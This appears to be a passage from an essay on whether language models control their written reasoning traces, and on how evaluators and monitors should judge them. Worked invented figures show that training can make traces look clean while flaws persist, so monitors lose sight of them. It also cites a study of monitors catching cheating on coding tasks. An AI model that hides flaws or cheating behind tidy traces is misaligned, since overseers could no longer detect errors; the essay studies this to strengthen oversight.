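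Kwon and colleagues' compliance rates measure only the first of these abilities. A model could ignore every instruction about capitals and commas and still correct its reasoning whenever it found a mistake. People also change their beliefs more readily in response to evidence than to orders, and we still apply standards of reasoning to them. A low compliance rate is therefore no reason to exempt a model from those standards, and since a simple program can put any text into capitals, a high rate is no reason to apply them.

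A trace is only partly like a belief, because it is also a piece of writing, and anyone can write "twelve pens cost £6" without believing it. An instruction may therefore affect what the model writes, what it believes, or both. An instruction that specifies the conclusion would help to distinguish these effects. If the pens cost £8 and a user tells a model to conclude in its trace that they cost £6, the model might write this but still answer £8. In that case it wrote the conclusion without relying on it, and its answer came from elsewhere. If it answers £6, the instruction has determined its answer without giving any evidence about the price. A model that refuses in its trace and answers £8 has failed to follow the instruction, but it has handled the question about prices better than the other two.

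Feldman's idea of a role also applies to a trace, though a trace has several roles. It is the working for an answer, so its steps ought to support that answer. It is also something the customer pays for, so it ought to be in the requested language and length. For a monitor, it is evidence, so it ought to show what the model is doing. A trace can do well in one role and badly in another, and Feldman's account doesn't settle which role should take priority.

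### What it takes to control a trace

The Harvard handout points out that Alston's argument assumes control has to be effective, meaning that someone who has it usually succeeds when they try. By that standard, the models that Kwon and colleagues tested didn't control their traces in general, since they usually failed to follow instructions about them. But DeepSeek-R1 did control the language of its traces, and Qwen3-32B learned from very small corrections to follow nearly all of the instructions in that test. Whether a model controls its trace therefore depends on the instruction and on the model's training.

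The other assumption is that control works in both directions. A person who controls whether an arm goes up can raise it or leave it down. According to the handout, Alston misapplied this assumption, because being able to stop believing something isn't the same as being able to believe the opposite, but the assumption itself is reasonable. So if a model always reasons in English, asking it to use English reveals little about its control over the language, and the evaluator has to ask for another language too.

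Where there is no natural opposite, a run without the instruction can serve as the comparison:

effect of the instruction = share of traces that comply when told to − share that would comply anyway

Suppose 35% of traces stay under a word limit when the model is instructed to follow it, but 20% would have done so without the instruction. The instruction then raised compliance by only 15 percentage points, which is a better measure of control than the 35%. The 35% is still the figure that matters to a customer who only wants short traces.

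### Four ways to judge a trace

People who call a trace "bad" may mean that the model is at fault, that the argument is poor, that the text reveals a problem with the model, or that someone designed the system badly. Of these judgments, only blame requires the model itself to have any control:

| Judgment | What it asks | Control it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Is the model at fault? | At least the ability to respond to reasons, and probably the ability to answer for what it does |
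| Quality of argument | Do the steps support the answer? | None |
| Evidence | What does the text reveal about how the model works? | None, but the reader needs to know how far anyone has shaped the text |
| Quality of design | Does the system produce traces that suit their purpose? | None by the model, though criticising developers assumes that they could have done better |

Blame is the most demanding kind of judgment. Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models respond to norms, since they revise what they have written when someone corrects them, but that they don't own those norms. A speaker who owns a norm treats a claim as a commitment that others can hold them to. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* adds that models can't make amends, suffer a penalty or persist as one coherent thing. The last claim is the most debatable, because it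 depends on whether "the model" means a running copy or the shared weights.

If these writers are right, nobody should blame a model for trace B, but someone else may be responsible for it. Developers are responsible for the type of reasoner they train, even though they can't foresee each trace, just as Emma is responsible for the type of digester she is. Boghossian's point about the illusion suggests, by analogy, that developers may not be at fault for a weakness they couldn't have expected, but that they ought to guard against it once they know their model produces sound-looking traces for wrong answers.

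We can judge an argument's quality even if its producer had no control over it. A valid proof is no worse for having come out of a photocopier. Similarly, Trace B is a poor argument even if the model couldn't have written a better one.

Less control over a trace can make it better evidence. Bernard Williams, whose work Hieronymi discusses, pointed out that people can't blush at will. A blush is good evidence of embarrassment partly because people can't produce or suppress it when it suits them. A trace is informative for a similar reason if neither the model nor its developers have adjusted it for the reader's benefit.

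Whether a trace is well designed depends on what the model is for. Developers of a model for schools might want short traces that pupils can follow, while developers of a model that runs a company's servers might care more about traces that reveal misconduct.

### How much a clean trace is worth

Some invented numbers show how shaping a trace changes its value as evidence. Suppose 10% of a model's answers come from a flawed process, such as subtracting 4 from the number of pens. The flaw shows in 80% of the traces that the flawed process produces, and 5% of the sound ones look flawed as well. The chance that a clean-looking trace comes from the flawed process is

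P(flawed | clean) = P(flawed) × P(clean | flawed) ÷ P(clean)

= (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

A clean trace is quite reassuring here, since the chance of a flaw has fallen from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that developers train the model to write tidier traces. The process is flawed as often as before, but the flaw shows in only 30% of its traces:

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

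A reader can now learn very little from a clean trace. If further training reduced the share of flawed traces that look suspicious to 5%, the same as for sound traces, the chance of a flaw would be 10% whatever the trace looked like.

The developers might not notice any of this. After the training, fewer traces look suspicious, which is also what they would see if the model had really improved. The table compares these possibilities for 3,000 answers. In the last column the training has cut the number of flawed answers from 300 to 100, and flaws show as often as they did before:

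| | Before training | After, if the model shows its flaws less | After, if it has fewer flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the flawed process | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Traces that look suspicious | 375 | 225 | 225 |
| Traces that look clean | 2,625 | 2,775 | 2,775 |
| Clean traces from the flawed process | 60 | 210 | 20 |
| Chance that a clean trace hides a flaw | 2.3% | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The number of suspicious traces falls from 375 to 225 in both of the last two columns. Developers who only counted these traces couldn't tell whether the model had improved or had just become better at looking sound, although a clean trace is about ten times as likely to hide a flaw in the second case. They need evidence from outside the traces. For example, they could ask for the price of 15 pens, which a model that subtracts 4 gets wrong, and count the wrong answers.

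Reading more traces may not help either, because a model that leaves something out of one trace will often leave it out of the next, and in that case the extra traces add almost no evidence. If flaws showed independently in each trace, three clean traces for the same question would reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.1% before the training and 4.3% after it.

The same arithmetic shows that training a model to produce more revealing traces can make a monitor's alarms far more informative, but the absence of an alarm only slightly more so. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment on programming tasks, a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before their training and 37.4% after it, with false alarm rates of 2.9% and 3.9%. Suppose that a tenth of the outputs involve cheating. Before the training, an output that the monitor flagged would have had only a 5% chance of involving cheating, which is below the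 10% rate among all outputs. Afterwards, the chance would be 52%. For an output that the monitor passed, the chance would fall from 10.1% to 6.7%.

All of these figures are based on a fixed average for the share of flaws that show in the trace. But a model might reveal harmless mistakes nearly every time and serious misconduct hardly ever. The average would then overstate how often the trace reveals the flaws a monitor most needs to catch.

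### Good form without a good argument

An instruction can improve the look of a trace without touching the inference. Suppose a user asks for numbered steps that end with a sentence beginning "Therefore". A model that would have written trace B could write this instead:

1. Start with 12 pens.
2. Subtract 4 to get 8.
3. Therefore, the pens cost £8.

Trace A doesn't follow the instruction, since its steps aren't numbered and it has no "Therefore", but its argument is good. The other trace follows the instruction perfectly but doesn't show where the 4 came from or how it gets from pens to pounds. If an evaluator gave half the marks for form and half for validity, the two traces would get the same score.

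Some instructions do ask for better reasoning. Hieronymi notes that one fact can be both evidence for a belief and a reason the belief is useful. If a student's exam is still five days away, a good result is more likely, because there is time to study, and optimism is more useful, because there is a weekend to enjoy. Similarly, the instruction "say what each number stands for" specifies a form, but a model that obeys it can't easily leave the 4 in trace B unexplained. It would have to write something like "4 is the number of groups, and each group saves £1", which turns B into a sound argument, or else write something plainly false. Evaluators should therefore check what an instruction requires before they treat compliance as only a matter of form.

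Even if obedience has no effect on reasoning, it can seem to. Kwon and colleagues found that models tended to obey less on harder questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It writes valid traces for 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, whether or not it obeys, and it obeys on 40 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Share valid overall |
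|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient traces | 36 valid of 40 | 5 valid of 10 | 82% |
| Disobedient traces | 54 valid of 60 | 45 valid of 90 | 66% |

The traces that follow instructions score 16 percentage points higher only because more of them come from easy questions, not because following instructions improves reasoning. Discarding the other traces before scoring would also leave mostly easy questions and make the model look better at reasoning than it is.

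### Failed instructions and failed reasoning

When DeepSeek-R1 used up its five-word limit by restating the limit, it still added 10 and 5 correctly. The failure shows a lack of control over length but is not evidence of weak arithmetic. Gottlieb and colleagues draw on a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). Someone who knows the rules of grammar may still garble a sentence when tired. Breaking an instruction can likewise be a slip in performance, and it may involve an ability unrelated to the question.

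Some failures do count against the reasoning. If a user says "count only the blue pens" and the model counts all the pens, it has worked on the wrong problem. If the model writes 40 words in its trace and then adds "I have used fewer than five words", that statement is false, and a grader should mark the step as an error. Other failures can be serious without being failures of reasoning. An assistant may reason correctly about whether to reveal a user's password but write the password in its trace, which gives the user good cause to complain.

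The instruction itself may also have damaged the argument. A model that keeps to a tight word limit may leave out steps it would otherwise have written, and a grader looking for coherence will mark the trace down. Comparing that trace with one from a model that had no limit would be unfair.

### Rules for an evaluator

An evaluator should report every instruction that could have affected the trace, including the user's request, the system prompt and any effort setting, along with any examples in the prompt that the model might have copied. The evaluator should also report whether software banned words or cut the trace off, and identify any sentences it inserted, because those aren't evidence of how well the model writes its own. Any known training on traces should be reported too. Outsiders often can't find out whether there was any, and in that case they should say so rather than assume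 there wasn't.

An evaluator should score validity and compliance separately, and the grader who checks the argument shouldn't give credit for compliance. The evaluator should also run the same questions without the instruction to see how much of the compliance would have happened anyway and whether the instruction made the arguments worse. Scores for easy and hard questions should also be kept separate, for the reason shown in the invented example.

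Before blaming a wrong answer on a bad step in the trace, the evaluator should test whether the answer depends on such steps, using the same instructions that produced the trace. A model may use its trace when it can write freely, but reason in its layers or in the visible answer when it has to write in an awkward format. If altering a step changes the answer to one the altered step supports, the evaluator has some grounds for saying that the model went wrong at that step. If the answer stays the same, the evaluator can say only that the trace contains an error.

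People who use traces to monitor a model also need to measure how often the traces reveal flaws, and to repeat the measurement after any training that could have affected the traces. They can give the model tasks in which they already know something has gone wrong, then count how many of the traces reveal it. Without an up-to-date figure, nobody can tell whether the chance of a flaw is 2% or 8% when a trace looks clean.

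Here is how the results might look for an invented model that has to answer 200 questions with its reasoning in numbered steps:

| Measure | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in numbered steps | 45% | 15% |
| Valid traces | 70% | 74% |
| Right answers | 81% | 82% |
| Altered steps that changed the answer as expected | 30% | 55% |

The instruction produced numbered steps in an extra 30% of traces and barely affected the answers or the validity of the arguments. But the answers followed altered steps much less often when the model was given the instruction, so the numbered traces are a poorer guide to how it reached its answers. A user who only wants a tidy explanation might not mind, but someone relying on the trace to catch mistakes would do better to leave the instruction out.
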